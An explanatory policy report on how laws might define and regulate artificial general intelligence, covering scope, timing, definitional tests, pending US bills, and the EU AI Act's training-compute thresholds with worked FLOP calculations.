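# Regulatory design for artificial general intelligence: scope, enforcement and timing

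## What a law for artificial general intelligence has to decide

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, but there is no agreed definition. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) uses roughly this wording. The International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, sets a higher bar by requiring AGI to equal or surpass people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) quotes that definition and adds that experts disagree about how to measure AGI, whether anyone can build it, and how soon. A system that writes software, drafts contracts and proves theorems better than most professionals, yet cannot plan a week of deliveries, might count as AGI under Schuett's definition but probably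 not under the Safety Report's.

Lawmakers have mostly worked with terms for systems that already exist. A general-purpose model, which American writers often call a foundation model, is an AI model that can power many different applications. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and a frontier developer is an organization that trains one. Whether AGI will develop from such models is an open question, and researchers were divided on it when Schuett wrote.

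"Regulation" also needs a definition, because American lawyers tend to use the word only for rules that agencies make. Schuett uses it for any binding legal rule meant to influence people's behaviour for a public purpose, whoever makes it. Under this definition, a statute that lets victims sue and a licensing scheme are both regulation.

### Why AGI troubles lawmakers

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills in the American states in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. Many of these deal with a known use, such as faked campaign videos or software that screens job applicants, and a legislator can describe the use and attach a duty to it. AGI is defined by its generality and has no fixed use, so Schuett expects little from a list of applications. Even today's models are hard to sort by purpose. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that a model able to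 write a phishing email can also write marketing copy, and that detailed knowledge of virology could help a vaccine maker or somebody building a weapon. This is one reason people disagree about whether the law should cover models or uses, a dispute that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers central to frontier AI policy.

The developers, on the other hand, are few. Toner and Fist, in *Regulating the AI Frontier*, reported after a series of workshops in 2023 that frontier training ran on tightly connected clusters of leading-edge chips, in large data centres belonging to a few companies. The most compute-intensive models then cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A regulator can find developers of that size fairly easily. But concentration also has a political drawback. Curl and Rozenshtein cite the legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that highly concentrated industries gain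 outsized lobbying power and capture the bodies that regulate them.

Bommasani and colleagues warn of severe and potentially irreversible harms from powerful AI, but note that experts disagree about how likely these are. Schuett describes the extreme case, in which a system surpasses human intelligence across the board and humanity permanently loses its influence over the future. Courts normally deal with injury by making the injurer pay. This assumes that payment can put something right and that a functioning court still exists to order it. Neither assumption holds in the extreme case, and the first already fails when a large number of people die.

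The worry has reached ordinary politics. In July 2026 the North Dakota Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Study* (2026) listed "AI exceeding human control" among the matters a committee had to examine. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from the November 2026 midterms in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The poll is weak evidence of concern about AGI, because the question combined AI with data centres, and much of the anger at data centres is about electricity and water.

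### The economic case for regulation

The basic argument for regulating a developer applies even if the developer acts in good faith and its model falls short of AGI. A developer that releases a model collects the revenue, but if someone uses the model to attack a hospital network, most of the loss falls on hospitals and patients who took no part in the sale. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality.

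Suppose a further round of safety testing costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The test removes $100 million of expected harm, ten times its cost. Now suppose the developer would bear only 5% of the loss, because victims cannot trace the harm to it or its money would run out. The test then reduces the developer's own expected loss by only $5 million, half the cost of the test, so a developer that considers only its own finances will skip it.

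Let *c* be the cost of a precaution, *d* the drop in the probability of an accident, *H* the size of the harm, and *s* the share of the harm that the developer bears. The precaution is worth taking for society when *c* < *dH*, but it pays the developer only when *c* < *sdH*. Whenever *s* is below 1, some precautions meet the first condition but not the second, so the developer has no financial reason to take them even though they are worth more to society than they cost.

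Competition can make this worse. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a race to the bottom in which competitive pressure leads developers to cut safety spending that gives them no market advantage. This is plausible, but they support it with a recorded discussion of the AI race, and measuring developers' safety spending would provide much better evidence.

One reply is that *s* may be larger than critics assume, because customers leave a company whose product causes a disaster, and ordinary tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, already makes some injurers pay. This reply has force for moderate harms but weakens as the harm grows, since a company can lose no more than everything it has. A developer worth $20 billion that causes $200 billion of damage bears at most a tenth of it.

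Another reply is that outsiders also share in the benefits. Bommasani and colleagues say medicine, agriculture, education and clean technology could gain, and a developer will not capture all of that value as revenue. A rule that counted only the harms to outsiders could therefore hold back models that do more good than damage. So the externality argument supports making developers take account of the risk they impose on others, but it is much weaker as an argument for stopping releases in general. It also does not determine which method to use. A legislature could order the $10 million test, or it could raise *s* by making developers pay for more of the harm they cause.

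### What, who, where and when

A legislature that accepts the case has to state when its law applies. Schuett divides this into four kinds of scope:

- Material scope: what the law regulates.
- Personal scope: whom it regulates.
- Territorial scope: where it applies.
- Temporal scope: when it applies.

One sentence of the European Commission's original proposal for an AI Act, quoted by Schuett, sets out what the law covers, who it applies to and where. It covers AI systems and applies to their providers and users, including providers outside the European Union if people use the system's output inside it. The dates on which duties begin are usually in a separate clause.

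A law's trigger is the fact that brings a system or an actor under it. The trigger might be the amount of computation used to train a model, or a developer's yearly revenue. A legislature can combine triggers so that a law covers only large models from large companies.

AGI makes each kind of scope harder to define. Schuett addresses only material scope, and he doubts that anyone can define generality precisely enough for a statute. Personal scope is harder because one company may train a model, a second may adapt it and a third may deploy it in a bank. Territorial scope is harder because training can take place in one country and the harm in another. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, treats use and development separately because of this sort of difficulty. He argues that governments can regulate the use of AI at home, but that their usual tools are much less effective for development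 at a global frontier. As for temporal scope, a law that takes effect in January has to settle how it treats a model that a developer trained in December and goes on selling for years.

### Two questions about timing

Temporal scope is a matter of dates. Two larger questions about time are easy to run together.

One decision is whether a rule applies before or after harm. An ex ante rule imposes a duty before any harm has happened; Curl and Rozenshtein's examples include licences, tests before release and restrictions on capabilities. Ex post liability is a duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Curl and Rozenshtein add that tort liability also prevents harm, because a company that expects to pay has a reason to be careful beforehand.

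The other question is whether the legislature acts early or late. It can pass a law before the dangerous systems exist, or it can wait for evidence or for harm. People probably confuse the two because of what happens when a legislature does nothing. Ordinary tort law stays in place, so waiting to legislate means relying on liability in the meantime, and a preference for waiting starts to look like a preference for liability. But someone can easily hold one without the other. All four combinations are possible, as two pending American proposals and two invented statutes show:

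| | Legislature acts early | Legislature acts late |
|---|---|---|
| **Ex ante rule** | The AI Kill Switch Act, a proposal that would make companies keep the technical means to shut their systems down, ahead of any catastrophe | A licensing law that a legislature passes after an AI system has blacked out a regional power grid (invented) |
| **Ex post liability** | A statute, passed before AGI exists, that makes a developer pay for all harm from a system that escapes its control (invented) | The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents, after such breaches have occurred |

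Crowell & Moring describe both real proposals, neither of which is law. The kill switch proposal would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a system had caused certain catastrophic incidents, so a single bill can impose duties that apply before harm occurs and others that apply afterward.

Whether a law is early or late depends on the danger it addresses. The hacking bill comes late for hacking, since AI agents have already broken into real systems. But it would be early for a far more capable system ten years from now, if the bill's liability rule also covered that system.

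### The law in December 2026

The main laws cover "general-purpose" or "frontier" models and their developers. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI", as Aspen Digital notes. Three American states have enacted frontier laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). California's has been in force since January 2026. The other two take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Connecticut has a narrower law. US federal measures remain largely voluntary, according to Tam's *United States*, and Congress has not passed the mandatory proposals before it. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech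 Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what they will do on AI.

None of these laws uses AGI as its trigger, but the term does appear in American federal law. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for the fiscal year 2026 orders the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee whose tasks include developing a policy for systems that approach or achieve AGI. The text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. It places no duty on any developer. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and ends at the close of that year. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) observe in *The NDAA* that it has no staff or budget of its own. The missing definition does little harm here, because officials can study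 AGI without defining it exactly, but a company that faces a fine needs to know whether the law covers its system.

The pending Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI, but for that purpose it generally identifies an advanced system by whether its training used at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

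### How scope, enforcement and timing limit one another

The number 10²⁵ is a proxy, something measurable that a law uses in place of the danger it is meant to reduce. Proxies are attractive because they can make a law easier to enforce, and Toner and Fist note that computation is relatively easy to define, measure and verify. But they expect that once heavy duties depend on it, developers will have a strong incentive to find creative ways of counting it. They compare this to the rule that American banks must report transactions above $10,000, to which customers have responded by splitting large payments into small ones. A trigger that works well for a light duty, such as registering a model, may thus fail for a heavy one, such as a ban.

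A legislature could write a law that applies to systems with a specified dangerous capability, but a regulator could enforce it only with the staff and tests to detect that capability. In 2023, Toner and Fist thought it was too early to write particular tests into law because no agreed set existed. They recommended that governments start by collecting information from developers.

Timing narrows the choice further. A legislature that acts early has no dangerous system to examine and must guess which measurable features will accompany the danger. If it waits, it can describe what went wrong, but the harm will already have happened, and the law may fit the last accident too closely. Ex ante rules also need sharper boundaries than liability does, because a developer has to know before release whether it needs a licence, while a court hearing a claim for damages can look back at what the system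 did. Liability, however, depends on the victim being able to prove the cause and the defendant being able to pay.

A draft federal bill from the AI company Anthropic, summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), offers one set of answers to these questions. The rules would cover a developer only if its models are very large and it has either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Outside evaluators would review these developers regularly and report any imminent risk to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. The department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control.

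These provisions depend on each other. The government would have to prove a danger before any harm occurred, so it would need evidence from inside the company. Regular outside review is a realistic way to get that evidence when there are only a few companies to review. But the bill's narrow scope would exclude a small laboratory that found a cheap way to build an equally dangerous model. A version broad enough to include that laboratory would also cover many harmless developers, and the evaluators would have to review them all.

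## Whether a statute can define artificial general intelligence

If a law forbids anyone to release an AGI without a licence, the definition of AGI decides who ends up in court. Researchers can live with several rival definitions, but a judge has to say yes or no about one particular system. Schuett proposes six requirements for legal definitions in general and gives a legal origin for each:

- Not over-inclusive: the definition leaves out cases that need no regulation, given the law's purpose. In the EU this follows from the principle of proportionality, under which Union action must not go further than the treaties' objectives require. American constitutional law has no such general principle, but proportionality plays a part in several areas of it.
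- Not under-inclusive: the definition takes in the cases that do need regulation. Schuett derives this from effectiveness, the degree to which a law achieves its aims.
- Precise: it is possible to tell clearly whether a case falls under the definition. The EU source is the principle of legal certainty. The American one is the vagueness doctrine, which the Supreme Court stated in 1926: a statute violates due process if people of common intelligence have to guess at its meaning.
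- Understandable: people without expert knowledge can apply the definition, at least in principle. This rests on the same two doctrines.
- Practicable: officials and judges can settle a case with little effort, from information they typically have. Schuett treats this as good legislative practice.
- Flexible: the definition survives technical progress. This too is good practice.

The origins affect what happens to a bad definition. A court may strike down a law that is disproportionate or too vague, but a law that is only awkward to apply, or soon out of date, usually stays in force and works badly. Schuett warns that his list covers only two jurisdictions and is probably incomplete.

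It is also hard to make a definition both precise and durable. A figure such as 10²⁵ operations is precise but soon becomes outdated, while a phrase such as "human-level" can last for decades because it is so vague.

### Generality as a legal test

Schuett considers three ways to describe a risky system: how developers build it, what people use it for, and what it can do. When he wrote, nobody knew which technique would produce AGI, so a statute should not rely on a technique alone. He expects little from a list of uses, but allows that a law might distinguish types of AGI, such as systems that answer questions and systems that carry out commands. The decisive capability is generality, which he considers too vague to define in a statute.

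He does not test particular definitions of AGI, but those in use support his argument. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, count a system as AGI if it matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. Cheng and Gong (2024), in *Appraising Regulatory Framework Towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Under Digital Humanism*, attribute a similar definition to OpenAI. They also describe a Google DeepMind scheme with six levels of performance, under which the chatbots of 2023 were early forms of AGI, though they did not meet its stricter criteria. The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, reserves "full" AGI for a system that can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at least as well as top experts, a standard no single person meets. Depending on the definition, the first AGI appeared in 2023 or did not yet exist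 when Aguirre wrote.

Aguirre gives two reasons why "human level" cannot settle the definition. People differ enormously in their ability to do any kind of cognitive work, so there is no single level to match. Abilities that tend to go together in people may also occur separately in a machine, which can be far better than us at arithmetic and worse at planning. A legislature could address both problems by naming the comparison group, listing a hundred tasks and requiring a pass on eighty of them. But the law would then depend on a list of tests, and a developer could avoid it by limiting its system to seventy-nine passes.

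Schuett argues that leaving judges to define AGI only changes who has to solve the problem. Courts apply loose terms such as "reasonable care" every day, but he points out that vagueness is a matter of degree. He admits that this is partly a matter of legal tradition, since common-law scholars are more used to definitions developed by courts than civil lawyers are. "Reasonable care" works because judges have decided thousands of cases about drivers and surgeons, and can draw on them in each new case. With only a few developers, there would be very few AGI cases, and the first might be the most important.

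According to leaked documents cited by Aguirre, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. That definition is precise enough for an accountant to apply, but it would be useless as a safety law because it would miss a dangerous model that nobody had sold and cover a harmless one that sold well.

### Adding autonomy

Aguirre proposes reading AGI as "autonomous general intelligence", meaning a system that combines high autonomy (it acts independently), high generality (it handles a wide range of tasks) and high intelligence (it performs cognitive tasks well). A chess program is highly capable but narrow, while a chatbot that only answers questions is general but not very autonomous. Aguirre thinks this combination, so far unique to humans, is what most people have in mind when they worry about AGI, and he wants strict liability for developers of systems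 that have it.

Cheng and Gong find only two properties common to the usual definitions, versatility and intelligence, whereas Aguirre also requires autonomy. A system that answered every question expertly but never acted on its own would be AGI on their account but not on Aguirre's. Requiring autonomy improves a law about losing control of machines, because it exempts many useful tools, but it leaves a gap in a law about weapons, because a system that only gives expert advice on virology can still help someone make a biological weapon.

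Each of the three properties is also a matter of degree, and Aguirre says that his categories mark points on continuous spectra. A statute would need a cut-off for each property. The cut-off for autonomy is especially hard to set because autonomy depends on how the model is deployed as well as on the model itself. A customer can connect a chatbot to a bank account and a code editor and leave it running overnight, so a product might fall outside the definition on the day of release and inside it a week later.

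### Recursive self-improvement as a substitute

Schuett suggests that lawmakers could define capabilities that might lead to AGI instead of defining AGI itself. His example is recursive self-improvement, which he defines as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". This definition doesn't require comparing the system with human beings. The capability is also plausibly linked to the danger, since a system that kept improving itself might become too capable for people to supervise.

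Read literally, though, the definition covers a spam filter that learns from each message and a chess program that trains by playing against itself. Schuett himself finds that definitions based on capability meet his requirements of being precise, understandable, practicable and flexible, but are both over- and under-inclusive.

It is also hard to say where self-improvement begins. Aguirre describes a cycle in which AI systems first generate training data, then write their own tools, and finally improve themselves without help. In March 2025 he thought data generation was just beginning and fully autonomous self-improvement was not yet possible. Suppose a laboratory's model writes most of the code for its successor while engineers choose the experiments. The successor is a different model, so a defence lawyer could argue that no system has improved "its own" performance. Common Dreams' *Sanders,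 Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes self-improvement more narrowly, as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. A laboratory could escape that wording by having one engineer approve every step.

Schuett's general advice is to combine several elements in one definition. A statute might require both self-improvement and a measured gain in the system's ability to do AI research. That would exclude spam filters, but the regulator would also have to prove the gain.

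The table applies the six requirements to four candidates, including definition by outcome. Schuett calls his scoring subjective, and the judgments in the table are equally open to argument.

| Requirement | Human-level performance across tasks | "Could cause extinction" | Autonomy, generality and intelligence combined | Recursive self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Fails if the bar is an average person, since it covers ordinary chatbots | Fails if any chance at all counts | Better: spares passive tools and narrow agents | Fails: covers a self-tuning spam filter |
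| Not under-inclusive | Fails: misses a narrow system that designs pathogens | Fails for disasters short of extinction | Fails: misses a dangerous adviser that takes no action itself | Fails: misses dangerous systems that stay as they are |
| Precise | No: which people, and which tasks? | No: how likely is "could"? | No: three scales without cut-offs | Partly: "its own" is unclear |
| Understandable | Yes, on the surface | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
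| Practicable | Doubtful: needs a large set of tests | No: nobody has an accepted way to estimate the chance | Doubtful: autonomy varies with the set-up | Doubtful: the evidence lies inside the developer |
| Flexible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four are flexible because they mention no particular technology or number, which is also much of the reason none of them is fully precise.

### Defining AGI by what it might cause

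Some campaigners would avoid the technical questions and ban whatever could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a forum post from 2025, a lawyer argues that such a ban cannot work. The argument runs as follows:

1. A ban can prevent a catastrophe only if it applies before the catastrophe happens.
2. If the law defines AGI by the extinction it causes, nobody can tell that a system is AGI until it has caused extinction.
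3. After extinction there is nobody to enforce the law.
4. So the ban never operates.

The conclusion follows, but the premise about when we can recognise an AGI holds only for a definition by actual outcome. The wording that the lawyer attacks usually says "could", and that describes a danger present now. An inspector can close a bridge that could collapse while it is still standing. One of the lawyer's own comparisons supports this reply. European data protection law lets regulators fine a company for inadequate security even if no breach has occurred, and it requires security appropriate to the risk. (Another of the comparisons, strict liability for defective products, does not help the argument, because the manufacturer pays only after the defect has done damage.)

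A law can therefore refer to foreseeable risk and still apply in time, but it is less clear whether a court could use it. The bridge inspector has load calculations and a long record of collapses, while nobody has comparable evidence for human extinction. If the prosecution's expert put the chance that a model will cause extinction at 3% and the defence's expert put it at one in a million, the word "could" would not help the judge choose between them, because both figures are above zero. A 1% threshold would make the statute look precise, but the court would still have no measurement to compare with it.

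Foreseeable risk is a better test when the harm is smaller and the route to it is known. Anthropic's draft bill takes this approach by having a judge consider near-term dangers such as cyberattacks. Evaluators can at least test whether a model helps people break into computers.

The lawyer would rather copy arms control, which restricts specific precursors to a catastrophe: 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The AI counterparts, which the post offers only as illustrations, might be the ability to replicate without help, to acquire resources on a large scale, or to deceive systematically. This is a sensible direction, but these abilities are harder to measure than weapons material. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and physicists know how much of it a bomb needs. Deception has no unit, and there is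 no theory for working out how much of it makes a system dangerous. Training compute is the closest equivalent to plutonium because it can be counted, but the lawyer regards limits on it as a blunt proxy.

The post also explains why the usual tolerance for vague legal terms should not extend to AGI. Society survives when a court confuses murder with manslaughter, and the prospect of prison keeps people well away from breaking the law. The lawyer expects an AGI ban to carry only fines, as the EU's AI Act does, and expects companies to treat it as multinationals treat tax law, staying legal while avoiding, at a guess, 80% of what the law was for. A ban could carry prison terms instead, but American courts demand more precision from criminal statutes than from civil ones. A legislature that used prison terms to keep companies from edging up to the legal limit would therefore have to define AGI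 more precisely.

### GPT-6 Astra before a judge

The results of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show how a definition might fare in practice. The ARC Prize Foundation tested the model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, which treats every company's model alike. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed to help the model manage its working memory. OpenAI said in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model "saturates" the benchmark. ARC Prize said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, disputed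 that Astra was AGI.

Suppose a statute made it a crime to release AGI without a licence, and defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. A prosecutor would cite the 99.9% figure. To avoid a conviction, OpenAI's lawyers would cite the 62.7% figure, even though the company had advertised the higher one.

The judge would first have to decide what "system" means. If it means the model alone, testing with the standard harness seems fairer. If it means what customers can use, the memory features may be part of it. Careful drafting can settle this. A statute could cover any system that "can easily be modified" to reach the standard, and adding a known harness is surely an easy modification.

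But the higher score would not be enough to win the case, because ARC-AGI-3 tests one kind of task and the imagined statute requires a wide range. The prosecutor would need evidence about law, medicine, planning and many other fields, and for each one the defence could ask which humans the model had matched. Expert witnesses would disagree, just as ARC Prize and Marcus already decline to make the claim a headline might make. In a criminal trial, that disagreement could amount to reasonable doubt. American courts also tend to read a genuinely ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and OpenAI could argue that the provision was too vague to enforce. OpenAI would probably win on at least one of these grounds.

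A civil regulator could apply a definition more easily than a prosecutor would, because it would not have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. It could also decide before release, under a procedure set by the statute. A legislature could therefore define AGI as any system that a named agency finds to be AGI, based on published tests. Companies would then know whether their systems were covered, but the agency would be writing the definition and would face the same questions about people, tasks and harnesses.

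### What legislators have written

Mahler (2022), in *Regulating Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, asked whether the AI Act, then a proposal, was relevant to AGI. He noted that it directly regulated only specific types of narrow AI (AI that excels only in a given context). Because scenarios of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) were uncertain and disputed, he concluded that regulating existing narrow AI should come first. This conclusion is out of date, since the Act now has rules for general-purpose models, but it concerns which AI to regulate first and does not depend on whether anyone can define AGI.

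Schuett noticed something odd about the same proposal. It defined "AI" broadly, but that term was an "empty shell", because the real work fell to annexes that listed techniques and high-risk applications. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 has a similar structure. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has, or could easily acquire through modification, all of three characteristics. It can let a device or software:

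- work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and toward broad objectives;
- match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks;
- potentially show a capacity to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control, posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity.

This definition is close to Aguirre's combination, with self-modification and a catastrophic risk added. Requiring all three characteristics narrows it, but "potentially" and "could plausibly" loosen it again. It also sets a surprisingly low bar for superintelligence. The term usually means AI beyond AGI, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains, but here a system need only match people, which is how many writers define AGI.

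The loose definition would do little damage, because no penalty depends on it. The fine of at least $1 million a day applies to developers of an "advanced" system, which the bill defines by training compute above 10²⁶ operations. The bill makes superintelligence a subject for study. The Department of Energy would help Congress judge whether systems might reach it and, if that seemed likely, would propose responses, possibly including nationalisation.

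Much more depends on the definition in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their summary from early September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who violate the act's prohibitions and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The summary's definition covers AI that matches or exceeds human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or could easily do so after modification. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that chatbots already equalled typical people across a wide variety of tasks. If so, the ban would have covered products that millions of people were using.

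By 23 September the sponsors had narrowed the definition. The wording that Common Dreams quotes replaces "a broad range" of domains with "most" and no longer covers a system that only equals people. The bill's other test is whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity. Because this test is based on a possible outcome, it applies before any harm occurs, but a prosecutor would have to prove that a system could do either when it had not tried to.

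According to Roll Call, the bill would also prohibit precursor characteristics, including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Evaluators can examine these one at a time, which is an advantage over "superintelligence". But a poker program deceives humans whenever it bluffs, and a chemistry tutoring program may give a little help to a weapons designer. To avoid banning such programs, legislators or an agency would have to specify which kinds of deception count, how much help is too much, and which test to use.

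## Covering systems by training compute or capability

Lawmakers have used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, as a proxy for danger. They have done so partly because developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training begins, since they have to reserve the chips, while nobody can test how well a model deceives people or designs pathogens until it has been trained. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as a single addition or multiplication.

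### Why lawmakers count operations

Training compute is a useful proxy for capability only if the two rise together. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, reviews the evidence from scaling laws, which show that a model's prediction error falls predictably as its training data and compute grow. Models with lower errors have usually been better at economically useful tasks. But the link between compute and capability is loose, since some models have gained abilities that nobody forecast and many have fallen short of expectations in practical use.

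Compute is also fairly easy to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out two ways to estimate it. A developer can multiply the number of chips by the running time, the top speed of each chip and the average share of that speed in use. For example, 10,000 H100 chips, a common type, would take a little over three weeks to perform 10²⁵ FLOP at the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in an example. Or the developer can use the size of the model and the amount of training data, as in the example further below. Bommasani and colleagues add that the operator of the computing facilities may be able to check the figure from outside.

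A count of operations reflects both the model's size and the amount of data. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 600 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) whose training took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but took only 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, because its developer trained it on less than a tenth as much text. A law based on size alone would rank the second model above the first.

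### The European presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, and the European Commission uses training compute to help decide which models qualify. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. But a model that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify, even if it took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and one trained with less compute than the threshold still qualifies if it competently performs a wide range of tasks.

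Some of these models count as general-purpose models with systemic risk, and their developers have extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

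A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it, which can be before training starts. The developer may include arguments that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Suppose a studio trains a video generator with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Models for different media use vastly different amounts of compute, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, so the studio might use benchmark results to show that its generator is far less capable than the most capable models. The studio has to supply the evidence, and the extra duties apply while the Commission considers it. The studio cannot rely on promised safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model that needs safeguards against systemic risk still poses that risk, and its developer has to keep managing it. If the Commission accepts the studio's arguments, the studio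 must notify it again when the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria, set out in an annex to the Act, include the number of parameters, benchmark results and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users, according to Bommasani and colleagues. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. A July 2026 amendment postponed other parts of the Act, but the rules for general-purpose models still apply as planned, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

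Several American measures set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models above that threshold to the government, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework used it to identify "controlled models", and the bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal uses it for "advanced" systems. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates from April 2025 that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and only two exceeded 10²⁶.

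### A worked example

For a standard language model, a good approximation of training compute is

*C* = 6*ND*

where *C* is the number of FLOP, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, the short pieces of text on which the model trains. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust the model.

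Take a model with 10¹¹ parameters and a training set of 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens:

6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is 10% below the European line. The developer then carries out post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. If post-training takes another 20%, the total becomes

1.2 × (9 × 10²⁴) = 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is 8% above the line. Both calculations describe the same finished model, so its legal status depends on whether "training" includes post-training.

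Under a recital to the EU's AI Act, training compute includes the computation used for activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) and generating synthetic data. The European Commission asks developers, as a general rule, to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities.

Synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for use in training, can also determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose, leaving post-training aside, that the developer used a model of the same size to write 6 trillion tokens and kept a tenth of them for its training set. Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and brings the total to 1.02 × 10²⁵. Counting only the text that the developer kept would give a total of 9.12 × 10²⁴. The Commission counts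 discarded text as well unless the synthetic data is publicly accessible, so this model would normally be above the threshold.

The Commission excludes some computation from the total, including safety tests and failed experiments. It also excludes the training of the larger parent model in distillation, a method in which a small model learns from the outputs of a bigger one. This could matter because the small model can acquire abilities that took far more than 10²⁵ FLOP to produce in the parent.

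In practice, the boundary is less sharp than it appears. The Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%. A reported 9 × 10²⁴ could be an honest estimate of a true figure anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵, a range that includes both answers in the example. Developers may also arrange their training to stay just below a threshold.

### How many models will cross a fixed line

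A fixed line covers more models every year as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning forecast how many, using a database of notable models from the research organisation Epoch AI. Their method has three steps:

1. They project the total computation for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of 6.3, the past growth in training compute in the database, and 3.4, a figure from another forecast to which they give three times as much weight.
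2. They assume that 40% of this computation goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the way developers did from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one took about 90% of it.

They ran the simulation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

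| Training compute | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

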